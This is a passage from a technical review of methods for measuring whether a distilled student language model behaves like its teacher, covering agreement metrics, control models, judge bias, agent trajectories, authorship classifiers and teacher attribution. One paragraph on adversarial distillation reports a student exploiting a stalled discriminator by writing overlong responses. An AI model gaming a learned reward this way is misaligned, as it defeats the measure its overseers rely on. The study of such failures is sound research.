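For the perfect copy, all three terms are 0.68, so the gap is 0. For the student that always shows the behaviour, the formula gives ½(0.68 + 1) − 0.80 = 0.04, which is the square of the true gap of 0.2. The overconfident student now correctly scores worse than the perfect copy.

All three terms can be estimated from pairs of samples. If eight of ten teacher samples show the behaviour, then 28 pairs match because both show it and one pair matches because neither does, so 29 of the 45 pairs agree. Researchers then average the squared gaps over all prompts and take the square root, which gives the typical difference between the two models' rates on a prompt. Subtracting one observed rate from the other is simpler, but sampling noise inflates the apparent disagreement. With ten samples each, two identical models with a true rate of 0.8 would have observed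 rates that differ by about 0.18 (root mean square). The formula removes this noise on average, although its estimate for a single prompt can be far off or negative.

Tieman and Markou use repeated samples similarly. They draw five answers per question from each model and compare every answer from one model with every answer from the other, which gives up to 25 pairs. Taking only each model's most common answer would discard the variation between samples.

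Rates per prompt are also the right data for checking a finding about the effect of changing a prompt. Suppose a model drops correct answers more often when a user claims to be a professor. Researchers can calculate the change in that rate on each question for both models and compare the changes. High agreement on the original questions can't replace this comparison. Chlenski and colleagues found that the models they studied matched each other better in their answers than in how they responded to deleted text.

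### Two control models

Suppose a student agrees with its teacher on 86% of prompts. To know how much of that agreement came from learning from this teacher, researchers also need to measure how often the starting model agrees with the teacher, and how often a second student does after being trained in the same way on a different teacher's answers. The second student's result shows how much agreement the first student would have reached by training on *any* capable model's text. The figures in this table are invented.

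| Compared with one sample from the teacher | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 78% |
| Student of a different teacher | 84% |
| Student of the teacher under study | 86% |
| Another sample from the teacher | 90% |

The student gained eight points over its starting model, but six of them also appeared in the student that had never seen this teacher's text, so only two are specific to the teacher. Without the middle rows, a researcher might conclude that distillation had made the student a close copy. The 86% is still a valid measure of how well the student predicts the teacher on these prompts. But most of it may reflect what capable models have in common, so it gives little reason to expect agreement on a behaviour where capable models differ.

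Stanton and colleagues introduced a control of this kind for image classifiers. They distilled a second student from an independent teacher and measured its agreement with the first student's teacher. The second student often agreed with that teacher nearly as much as the first student did. In such cases, they argue, the students agree with the teacher because they classify images well, not the reverse.

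The second teacher should come from a different developer and be about as capable as the first, or a difference in ability could be mistaken for a difference in inheritance. This control cannot be run for a released student whose training data are private. An easier substitute is to compare both the student and its starting model with several models that did not teach it. If the student moved towards its teacher but not towards the others, general improvement is a less likely explanation.

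### Choosing the prompts

An agreement rate applies only to the kind of prompts it was measured on. A study of refusals to medical questions needs medical questions that the models might plausibly refuse, because high agreement on arithmetic is not evidence of agreement on those refusals. The prompts should also vary in the ways the finding is meant to cover. A finding about medical questions in general needs prompts that differ in topic, phrasing and length, and probably some conversations of more than one turn.

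Including a question that every capable model answers the same way raises agreement without adding evidence. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared which software tools different models chose for a task. Any model that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, but looking up the reservation first is optional. Counting the unavoidable tools as well as the optional ones raised similarity between models from different developers and the study's reference model by an average of 12.2 percentage points. Researchers can apply the same idea to ordinary prompts by running several unrelated models and reporting agreement separately for the prompts on which those models differ.

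Prompts from the distillation data are a poor test of how well a student matches its teacher on new inputs. In one of Stanton and colleagues' experiments, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on 95% of the images used for distillation, but on fewer than 80% of new ones. Agreement on the training images also didn't reliably rank distillation methods, since the method with the lowest agreement on them had higher agreement on new images than some of the others. With a language model, removing exact copies of the training prompts isn't enough, because reworded copies may inflate agreement almost as much.

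New prompts can still resemble the training data closely, so researchers should add some that don't. For a student trained on short English chats, these might be long documents, other languages, tasks with tools, or a system prompt that never appeared in training. Averaging the results with those from familiar prompts would hide any difference in agreement. If a student agreed with its teacher on 90% of 900 familiar prompts and 50% of 100 unfamiliar ones, the combined figure would be 86%, but the 50% would be the relevant number for a finding about unfamiliar conditions.

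Researchers often discover a behaviour on the prompts where the student shows it most strikingly. Some of those prompts will have stood out by chance, so even the student's rate on them will fall when researchers sample it again. A fair comparison uses new samples from both models, preferably on prompts chosen before anyone looked at the student's answers.

### Errors made by the judge

Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare automatically, but most behaviours need a judge, either a person or a language model, to read and label each response. If the judge makes random mistakes, agreement looks lower than it is. For example, if a judge mislabels 10% of responses, a student and teacher that behaved identically on every prompt would get matching labels only 82% of the time (0.81 when the judge is right about both responses, plus 0.01 when it is wrong about both). The same errors affect teacher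 self-agreement if the same judge labels both sets of samples, so it remains a reasonably fair baseline for the student's agreement with the teacher.

A judge's systematic errors can make two models appear to agree when they don't. Suppose that both models open their answers to risky questions with a warning, and that the judge counts any such warning as a refusal. On 20 of 100 prompts, the teacher gives the warning and then answers, while the student gives the warning and stops. The judge wrongly records all 20 as matches. This error is especially likely when comparing a student with its teacher, because students tend to pick up their teacher's style.

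Language models used as judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark free-form answers to 8,707 difficult questions as correct or incorrect, without showing them the right answers. They also measured each model's accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%). Across all judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks, even after the team controlled for accuracy (partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65).

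These judges assessed whether answers were correct, so the size of the bias may be different for labels such as "refusal". The bias is still a risk in a study of a proxy, because a judge from the teacher's family may rate both the teacher and a student that learned its style too favourably, and a judge from the student's family may favour only the student. Choosing a judge from a third family helps, but Goel and colleagues found the bias across families too. It is safer to have people label a random sample of responses from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, and to use those labels to calculate the judge's error rate separately for student and teacher.

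Language models apply some labels unreliably. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, four judge models classified the way agents worked through tasks, and judges from different families agreed barely more than chance (a kappa below 0.05). A fixed rule is better when it can identify the behaviour, such as whether the agent ran a test before submitting its work.

### How close students come to their teachers

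Early evidence from image classification shows that a student can fail to match its teacher even under favourable conditions. On handwritten digits, Stanton and colleagues produced a small student that agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the best of many training methods reached only 86% agreement when the teacher was a group of five networks. A student with the same architecture as its single-network teacher did no better, although it could in principle have become an exact copy.

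The obstacle was training itself. In a simplified version of the experiment, training for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the training images only from 79% to 83%. Students reached nearly 100% only when they started with weights already partway towards the trained teacher's. Starting from the teacher's initial weights gave 77.1% agreement on new images, against 77.2% from a random start. Sharing a starting model matters a great deal for subliminal learning, but it did not produce a closer copy in this experiment.

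Stanton and colleagues also found that the most accurate student was not always the one that agreed most with its teacher. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) partly revise this conclusion in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. They trained pairs of students on different fractions of the teacher's data. In each pair, one student was trained on the teacher's outputs and the other on the correct labels. The larger the distilled student's lead in agreement with the teacher, the larger its lead in accuracy, though agreement never reached 100%. The two results are compatible because a trend across very different amounts of data may not hold among students trained on the same amount.

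*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studied open language-model students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smaller Qwen students agreed with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher on up to 89.1% of final answers in AddSub and 94.5% in MultiArith, two sets of simple arithmetic problems. These figures are not corrected for chance, and two models that are good at arithmetic will often agree. Students with higher scores tended to agree less with their teachers, with a rank correlation of −0.63 on MultiArith and weaker negative correlations on the other five mathematics sets.

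Ramesh and colleagues then compared the wording of the students' reasoning with that of their teachers. Distillation made the wording more similar, but this similarity barely correlated with a student's score (0.01 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems). A student may therefore reach the teacher's answers by different steps. The team left open-ended instructions out of its agreement figures because free-form responses have no single final answer to match.

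A student can also agree with its teacher on typical answers but vary more or less than the teacher does. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the teacher and trained students on its answers to biomedical questions. With one teacher answer per prompt, the students' answers varied less than the teacher's. Measuring agreement between single samples can reward this overconfidence. In another experiment, 20 students with the same training data and initial weights varied very slightly more than the teacher. Researchers therefore have to measure the direction of the error on their own student, because they can't predict it.

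Training students on several teacher answers per prompt may help them match the teacher's uncertainty. Cui and Pei measured how well variation in the students' answers tracked variation in the teacher's, and the score rose from 0.071 with one teacher answer per prompt to 0.138 with five. But a model they fine-tuned without distillation scored 0.151, so the improvement may have had little to do with learning this teacher's particular uncertainty. This is another example of why an agreement score needs a control.

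Cui and Pei also found that small random changes to a student's initial weights could lower its similarity to the teacher and make students differ more from one another. An agreement figure from one student therefore may not hold for another trained in the same way. Researchers who train their own students can repeat the training a few times and report the range of agreement. GPT-2 is far smaller than any current closed model, so the sizes of these effects probably won't carry over to those models.

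These studies show that high scores are a poor guide to agreement. None of them measured item-level agreement on behaviours such as refusal or flattery, so they don't provide a typical agreement figure for those behaviours.

### Agents and their use of tools

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching files, editing code and running tests. Researchers compare agents' trajectories, the records of the steps each agent took, because two agents can both succeed in very different ways, and comparing only their final results misses much of their behaviour.

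For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its student SWE-agent-LM-32B, *Agent trajectories as programs* counts how often each agent uses each kind of action and measures the distance between the two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With M as the average of distributions P and Q, and H as entropy, the divergence is

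H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

The distance between student and teacher was 0.250. It was 0.518 between models from the same family but different generations, and 0.533 between runs of one model in two different scaffolds (the software that gives an agent its tools). Student and teacher also shared a habit of going straight from creating a file to running a test. Claude, the teacher, did this at 9.7 times the baseline rate, and the student did it at 6.0 times.

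This looks like strong inheritance, but the comparison covers only one student and has no figure for the starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, which may already have been close to Claude in the same scaffold. The divergence also compares totals over all tasks, so, like a pair of average scores, it can hide differences on individual tasks. Two agents could use each action equally often but on different tasks. By another measure in the same paper, the student's trajectories shared only about a fifth of Claude's tool signatures, both on tasks it solved (20.4%) and on tasks it failed (19.3%).

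Yang and colleagues compare agents task by task. Their Action Graph Similarity (AGS) averages three scores. The first is the share of optional tools that both agents use or both skip. The second compares habits such as checking a record after changing it or retrying after an error. The third compares how the agents feed one tool's output into the next. A separate measure, Response Pattern Similarity, uses a language model to rate how alike the agents' messages are, from 1 to 5.

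The team tested AGS on a known case of distillation by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 customer-service trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before and after training, they compared the model with Claude and with DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the training. The table also includes a plain comparison of the order and connections of all tool calls, measured by graph edit distance and converted to a similarity.

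| Comparison | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AGS with Claude (the teacher) | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| AGS with DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Plain graph similarity with Claude | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Plain graph similarity with DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

On the plain measure, the student moved almost as far towards DeepSeek-R1 as towards its teacher, which suggests that it mostly got better at the tasks. Only AGS separated the teacher's influence from general improvement. Before training, the Qwen model was closer to DeepSeek-R1 than to Claude on AGS, so a single measurement after training would have understated how much it had changed. The experiment had one student and one comparison model. It did not include a student of a different teacher, which would have shown whether training on any capable agent's trajectories has a similar effect.

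Similarity alone can't establish that one model learned from another. Among 16 models from other developers, Kimi-K2 in its thinking mode had the highest AGS with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 82.7%, close to Claude Opus 4.1's 83.0%. Yang and colleagues interpret this as inherited behaviour, but they have no record of Kimi-K2's training to confirm it. Across the same 16 models, similarity in messages correlated only moderately with similarity in tool use (0.49, just short of statistical significance), so an agent that writes like Claude doesn't necessarily use tools like Claude.

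## Can a classifier tell the student's answers from the teacher's?

An attribution check uses a classifier to predict whether the student or the teacher wrote a response. The classifier can use any pattern in the text, so it can pick up differences that measures of behavioural agreement miss because they cover only the behaviours researchers thought to label. If the classifier does better than guessing, the two models' texts differ in some way. If it doesn't, the texts may be very similar, or the classifier may be too weak to detect the differences.

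The test has four steps:

1. Send the same prompts to both models, with the same system prompt, length limit and sampling settings.
2. Divide the prompts into a training part and a test part, keeping both responses to a prompt in the same part.
3. Train the classifier on the responses in the training part, each labelled with the model that wrote it.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part, where guessing would give 50%.

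Because both models answered every prompt, the topic of a response doesn't give away its author.

### How recognisable models are

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, ran this test on many groups of models. As the classifier, they fine-tuned a language model that converts text into numerical features, using 10,000 responses per model for training and 1,000 for testing. With five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), the classifier correctly identified the source of 97.1% of responses, compared with 20% for guessing. For pairs of these models, accuracy was between 97.2% and 99.9%.

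Related models were harder to tell apart. With four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The hardest pair to separate was the 14B and 32B models, at 63.1%. The team also trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of sampling settings using answers from a single Llama model. Accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%, so different settings were far harder to tell apart than different models.

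To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the five chat models' responses and trained new classifiers on the altered text.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words replaced by a placeholder | 73.1% |
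| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

A classifier can identify a model well from word choice alone. For example, GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". But paraphrasing and translating the answers replaced most of the wording and lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about six points, so the models must also differ in what they include. Some of that difference remained even when the answers were summarized.

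Newer models are just as recognisable. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained Sun and colleagues' classifier on text from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, and it identified the right family 99.56% of the time. Its accuracy was 95.04% on new kinds of text, written under a different system prompt, but fell to 71.98% on later versions of the same families and 65.27% on new kinds of text from those later versions. A classifier trained on an older version of a teacher is therefore unreliable for judging students of a newer version.

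Some current models can recognise a developer's style without training for the task. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 one text at a time and asked which model had written it. It named the right company for 97.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but it never named the exact model for texts by models released in 2026. A check on a proxy has to separate two particular models, so it still needs a classifier trained on examples from both.

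### What happens after distillation

Sun and colleagues ran two experiments on students. In the first, they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. (Accuracy for the four Qwen models was also 59.8%, but guessing there would give 25%.) In the second experiment, they trained two copies of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on responses from different teachers, one from the instruction-tuned Llama and the other from the instruction-tuned Gemma. A classifier could tell these two students apart 98.9% of the time.

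So the training text largely determined how the students wrote, and their starting models mattered much less. But both experiments compared students only with each other. Two students of ChatGPT could resemble each other closely while both differing from ChatGPT in the same way, for example by making the same mistakes on difficult questions. Anyone studying a proxy therefore has to compare the student with the teacher directly.

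### From accuracy to distance

The accuracy of a two-way classifier has an exact connection to total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. Let P be the teacher's distribution over texts and Q the student's. A classifier amounts to a set R of texts that it labels "student". If half of the test texts come from each model, its accuracy is

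½[Q(R) + 1 − P(R)] = ½ + ½[Q(R) − P(R)]

The best classifier chooses the R that makes Q(R) − P(R) as large as possible, and that maximum is the total variation distance, TV. The best possible accuracy is therefore

(1 + TV) / 2

*Mimic and Classify* (2018) states the same result in terms of the error rate and calls it folklore. Since no classifier can be more accurate than the best possible one, an accuracy of *a* shows that the distance is at least 2*a* − 1. Accuracy was 59.8% for the two students of ChatGPT, so they were at least 0.196 apart, and 98.9% for the students of different teachers, so they were at least 0.978 apart.

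Suppose a student opens 70% of its answers with "Certainly" and its teacher opens 50% that way. A classifier that attributes an answer to the student whenever it opens with "Certainly" labels 70% of the student's answers and 50% of the teacher's correctly, so its accuracy is 60% and the distance is at least 0.2.

The formula requires equal numbers of texts from two models. If 90% of the test texts came from the teacher, a classifier that always answered "teacher" would score 90% without being able to tell the models apart. Averaging its accuracy on the teacher's texts with its accuracy on the student's texts corrects for this. The formula doesn't apply to the four-way result for the Qwen models, because the relationship is more complicated with more than two models. *Exact upper and lower bounds on the misclassification probability* (Pinelis, 2017) derives limits for that case.

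Test accuracy is also an estimate. With 1,000 test texts from each model, a classifier that measures 59.8% could have a true accuracy of about 58%, so a cautious researcher would claim a distance of at least 0.16. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) develops lower bounds like this one for finite samples.

### What a small distance would guarantee

By the definition of total variation distance, the student's and teacher's rates of any behaviour that a judge can label from a text can't differ by more than that distance. If the distance were 0.05 and the student refused 30% of the prompts, the teacher would refuse between 25% and 35%. A small distance would be very useful because the same limit would apply to flattery, invented facts and even behaviours nobody had thought to measure.

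Even at a distance of 0.05, the teacher could show a behaviour in 5% of its answers that the student never shows. The distance is also an average over the prompts, so if medical questions make up a tenth of them, the two models' refusal rates on medical questions could differ by as much as 50 percentage points. The prompts therefore have to be of the kind the finding is about, as with any other measure of agreement.

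The classifier should receive the prompt as well as the response. If the student and teacher refuse different questions in the same words, a classifier that receives only responses, as Sun and colleagues' did, can't use those refusals to tell the models apart. When the prompt is included, the distance also limits the average gap between the two models' rates on individual prompts.

### Why a weak classifier's failure proves little

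The guarantee requires an upper bound on the distance, but a classifier can only establish a lower bound, even when its accuracy is low.

In Sun and colleagues' test of sampling settings, a classifier greatly underestimated the distance between two settings. One setting was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so, in principle, gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Random sampling will almost never reproduce a long answer word for word, so the true distance between the two settings is close to 1. The classifier's accuracy of 59.6% shows a distance of only 0.192. A classifier can detect only differences that carry over from its training prompts to new ones, and this one could not predict the exact answer greedy decoding would give to a new prompt.

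The true distance between two models is rarely small when their answers are long, because many tiny differences in token probabilities add up. The guarantee is more realistic for short outputs, such as a yes or no.

Results on the same texts also depend heavily on the classifier. On Ko and colleagues' five families, methods based on simple statistics, such as how predictable a text is to another model, scored between 44% and 76%, while fine-tuned classifiers scored above 99%. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned texts to the right company 97.8% of the time, while GPT-6.1 Sol was right 58.8% of the time on the same texts. Giving the classifier examples can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised only 62.2% of GPT-5.2's political analyses without examples. With a few examples in its prompt, it classified the texts of all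 four models almost perfectly.

Sun and colleagues' classifiers kept improving until they had about 10,000 training texts, so a researcher who has paid for a few hundred teacher responses will get a weaker classifier. Researchers who train their own student can leave several thousand of the teacher's responses out of distillation and train the classifier on them.

Before drawing conclusions from a classifier's failure to tell the student from the teacher, researchers should check that it can detect a difference of known size. One way is to replace 20% of the student's responses with the starting model's and train the classifier to tell this mixture from the student's unmixed responses. If the starting model's responses are easy to tell from the student's, the distance between the mixture and the student is about 0.2, and the best possible accuracy is about 60%. A classifier that scores 51%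 on this test would also miss a difference of that size between student and teacher.

### Why a large distance may be only style

High accuracy is reliable evidence of a difference, but the difference may be irrelevant to the finding. If a teacher always put its headings in bold and its student never did, a classifier would be right almost every time, even if the two models gave the same advice and refused the same requests. Sun and colleagues' classifier reached about 50% on the chat models using only the first token of each response. A large distance removes the guarantee that the two models behave alike, but they still may, and researchers have to measure the behaviour to find out.

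A recognisable style can have little effect on a later result. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Claude, Gemini and GPT models caption the same pictures, and a classifier identified which model had written each caption with more than 99% accuracy. They then gave the captions to an image generator. A classifier that saw only the generated images identified the captioning model at most about 50% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Tao and colleagues attribute this partly to image generators ignoring much of what a caption specifies, so the captions differed in content as well as style, but most of that difference had no recognisable effect on the images.

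Researchers can narrow down where a difference lies by removing parts of the text and training a new classifier on what remains. Processing both models' texts in the same way can never increase the distance between them. If accuracy is still 80% after all formatting is removed, the distance between the models' remaining text is at least 0.6. At the extreme, researchers can reduce each response to one label, such as "refused" or "answered", and the distance is then the difference between the two models' refusal rates.

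### Running the test on a proxy

Differences in length and formatting are the obvious things to remove first. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes cutting every teacher output to 2,048 tokens because differences in length would otherwise have made detection trivial. Length can differ a great deal between a teacher and its students. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5-Chat's answers to the Dolly prompts averaged 149 tokens. The 14B Qwen student's answers averaged 151 tokens after sequence distillation and 263 after the paper's own method.

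Stripping formatting and shortening responses afterwards is better than asking the models for short plain text. When Sun and colleagues gave such instructions to four open models, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% with a length limit and to 91.4% with a ban on formatting. An added instruction also changes the prompt, and the finding may not hold under the new prompt.

The starting model belongs in the comparison, for the same reason as in tests of behavioural agreement. This table uses invented figures.

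| Texts to tell apart | Original responses | Plain text, first 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and starting model | 98% | 94% |
| Teacher and student of a different teacher | 97% | 92% |
| Teacher and student | 85% | 68% |
| Two sets of samples from the teacher | 50% | 50% |

Here the student has moved towards its own teacher in particular, and much of what still separates them is formatting and length. But 68% means a distance of at least 0.36 in the plain text, so the result puts no useful limit on differences in behaviour. The last row guards against mistakes in collecting the data. If a classifier could separate two sets of samples from the same teacher, something other than the author would have to differ between them, such as a length limit. (Tests of whether two endpoints serve the same model use the same idea.)

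Another version of the check is to train the classifier on responses from only the teacher and the starting model, then count how many of the student's responses it assigns to the teacher. This count can mislead, because the classifier can only assign a response to a model it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of training, the classifier assigned 82.8% of its responses to ChatGPT, which doesn't show that Grok-2 had learned from ChatGPT. The same problem affects attempts to identify an unknown teacher.

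Researchers who train their own student can also repeat the test on checkpoints saved during training. The classifier's accuracy should fall as the student learns to write like its teacher, and a plateau well above 50% suggests that more training on the same data won't remove the remaining differences. Each checkpoint needs a newly trained classifier. An old one relies on features of an earlier student's answers, so its accuracy can drop when those features change, even if the student is no closer to the teacher.

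### When the classifier trains the student

Ye and colleagues' method, generative adversarial distillation, builds a classifier of this kind into training. Their classifier, called the discriminator, starts as a copy of the student and learns to give each response a score D, which should be higher for the teacher's response than for the student's response to the same prompt. Its loss is

−log σ(D(teacher's response) − D(student's response))

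where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The student writes eight responses to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. The discriminator then trains on the student's new responses, and the cycle repeats.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove what the ideal discriminator would learn. Apart from a constant for each prompt, its score is

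log(teacher's probability of the response / student's probability of the response)

Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and the student does the reverse. A scores log 4 and B scores −log 4, so the student learns to give A more often. Once the two models' probabilities are equal, every answer gets the same score and the student stops learning from the scores.

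Real discriminators fall short of this ideal, and a student can exploit their errors. When Ye and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator, the student found a weakness within about 300 training steps and began to write responses of up to 1,300 tokens, although the teacher's averaged 329. Continued updates prevented this collapse, but even then the discriminator could fall behind. Ma and colleagues recorded how often it scored the teacher's response above the student's during one run of Ye and colleagues' method. The average was 89.4%, but on six occasions the figure fell below 50%, once to 41.4%. A discriminator that prefers the student's responses to the teacher's has lost track of the difference between them, and its low accuracy at that point is no sign of a good student. (Comparing two responses to one prompt is also easier than labelling a single text, so these percentages can't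 go into the formula for distance.)

The discriminator's final accuracy is therefore a bad measure of how closely the student resembles its teacher, because training rewarded the student for making that discriminator fail. Researchers should validate with a separate classifier that was not used to train the student, preferably one built on a different model. They should train it after the student is finished, using new responses from both models to prompts that distillation never used. They also need a separate classifier if they used one to choose the best checkpoint or filter the training data, since both select for text that the original classifier cannot easily distinguish.

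## Does a student that writes like its teacher also behave like it?

Sun and colleagues' classifier identifies which model wrote a text. Teacher attribution is the harder task of identifying which model's outputs a student model was trained on. An attribution method receives text from the student and from several candidate teachers, then picks one candidate. None of the candidates wrote the student's text, so the method depends on patterns that the student picked up in training.

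Attribution methods mostly detect grammar and phrasing. If one correctly identifies GPT-4o as a student's teacher from the student's answers, the student has kept something of GPT-4o, but not necessarily its refusal behavior. A researcher who wants to use the student as a proxy for studying GPT-4o's refusals needs to check that separately.

### Finding the teacher in the student's grammar

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained copies of GPT-2 on text from five open models and tried to match each student with its teacher. They first measured how predictable the student's text was to each candidate, expecting it to be most predictable to the true teacher. This was unreliable. For example, Gemma gave low probabilities to its own student's summaries. Comparing the similarity of their wording separated true teachers from false ones barely better than guessing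 overall. On one set of questions, the wording of a student of Llama3-8B was slightly more similar to that of two other candidates (0.56) than to its teacher's (0.54).

Grammar was more informative. The team replaced each word with its part of speech, so "the old dog barked" became determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They recorded which of the 50 most common four-word patterns appeared in each text, trained a simple classifier on the teachers' patterns, and used it to identify each student's teacher from the student's texts. It was right between 51% and 71% of the time on seven data sets, where guessing would give 20%. A classifier that used words and short phrases scored between 44% and 68%, and was one point better than the grammar classifier on general instructions. The paper's running text gives different figures for some data sets. Like Sun and colleagues' classifier, both had to choose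 one of the candidate teachers, even if the true teacher was not among them.

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used similarity to estimate how heavily a model had been distilled. A judge model rated how closely responses matched GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 4.10, against 3.63 for Llama-3.1-70B. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored only 4.24. When they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data, its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. The score therefore responds to training, but this student had already seen the test prompts. Two capable models could also score highly without distillation, by answering the same questions well.

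### A method that survives further training

Released students have often had more training since distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method designed for this situation that needs only text from the student and the candidate teachers. SCOUT counts sequences of three to five parts of speech in the first 2,000 characters of each response. It averages each candidate's counts over all prompts to get a profile of that model's habits, such as Llama-3.3-70B's "Step 1" headings or Qwen3-8B's frequent "let me". SCOUT drops the 15% of patterns whose use varies least among the candidates, then measures the distance d from each of the student's responses to each profile.

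Some candidates write in such an ordinary way that most models seem close to them. SCOUT corrects for this by giving each candidate the score

Z = average over prompts of (d − μ) / σ

where μ is the average distance from the other candidates' responses to the same profile on that prompt, and σ is the spread of those distances. The lowest score wins. Suppose a student is 0.40 from candidate A's profile and 0.45 from B's, while the other candidates average 0.38 from A and 0.60 from B. If σ is 0.1 for both, A scores 0.2 and B scores −1.5. SCOUT picks B, because the student is unusually close to B and only as close to A as everyone else is. If the two best scores are too close together, SCOUT can decline to name a teacher.

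Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve released models descended from two small Qwen students of DeepSeek-R1. Ten of them had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any new text from R1. Given ten candidate teachers, SCOUT picked R1 for all twelve models on each of four sets of prompts. The method of Wadhwa and colleagues picked R1 for nine models on mathematics prompts but only one on conversation prompts.

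The twelve models share one teacher and two parents, so SCOUT's successes on them are not independent. The result on one set of conversation prompts also depended on the filter. When SCOUT dropped either no patterns or 25% of them, it identified R1 as the teacher of only one of the twelve. Jang and colleagues' own student models are a broader test, with three teachers and several starting models. SCOUT identified the right teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversations. When the team removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT never identified another model as the teacher.

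The same habits appear in students of closed models. Four series of open models moved towards GPT-4o's grammar when they were trained partly on its responses. After preference training and reinforcement learning, they were still closer to GPT-4o's grammar than their starting models were.

### Where attribution breaks down

SCOUT has trouble telling a teacher apart from its other students. Jang and colleagues took seven models trained on R1's text, and SCOUT picked R1 for all of them from the usual ten candidates. When they added the other six models to each one's candidates, SCOUT picked R1 for only one of the seven. A researcher whose candidates include several versions of one closed model should expect the same difficulty.

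Further training on a different teacher's answers can also hide the first teacher. In 36 such cases, SCOUT always identified the new teacher once the student had trained on about 200 of the new teacher's responses. Jang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 18 cases and 1,000 new responses, but removed the second teacher from the candidates. SCOUT then identified the first teacher in six cases, which is what guessing among the three remaining candidates would give. So a model may have learned from a teacher even when attribution fails to identify that teacher.

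Researchers who study a proxy can often avoid the problem with relatives because they have the weights of both the student and its starting model. The method in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* measures how much more probable each candidate's text is under the student than under the starting model, so the only thing it needs from the teacher is text. When Jang and colleagues ran it on the expanded list of candidates, it still picked R1 for six of the seven models. However, it did badly on conversation prompts, where it picked R1 for none of the twelve descendants on one set of prompts and for four on the other.

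### Tracing single sentences

Attribution gives one answer for a whole model, but a student's text can mix habits from its teacher with habits from its starting model. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore traces individual sentences. The researchers had a student solve a problem, then calculated the probability of each sentence in its solution under the teacher, the starting model and the student. They used the geometric mean of the sentence's token probabilities so that long sentences wouldn't score lower just for being long. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate their four categories.

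| Category | Teacher | Starting model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came from the teacher | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Left over from the starting model | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Already in both, made more likely by distillation | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Already in both, unchanged | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

In three released students, an average of more than 70% of the output was either sentences from the teacher or sentences that distillation had made more likely. Sentences from the teacher were most common early in an answer, where the student analysed the question and planned its approach, and were generally more common in correct answers. In the smaller students, wrong answers contained more of the sentences that distillation had made more likely.

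Training on the teacher's text can strengthen a habit that the starting model already had, until the student shows it far more often than the teacher does, so not every change after distillation can be credited to the teacher. Liu and colleagues' method can detect this, but it requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher did not write, so it is only practical with open teachers.

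### A student that takes its teacher's name

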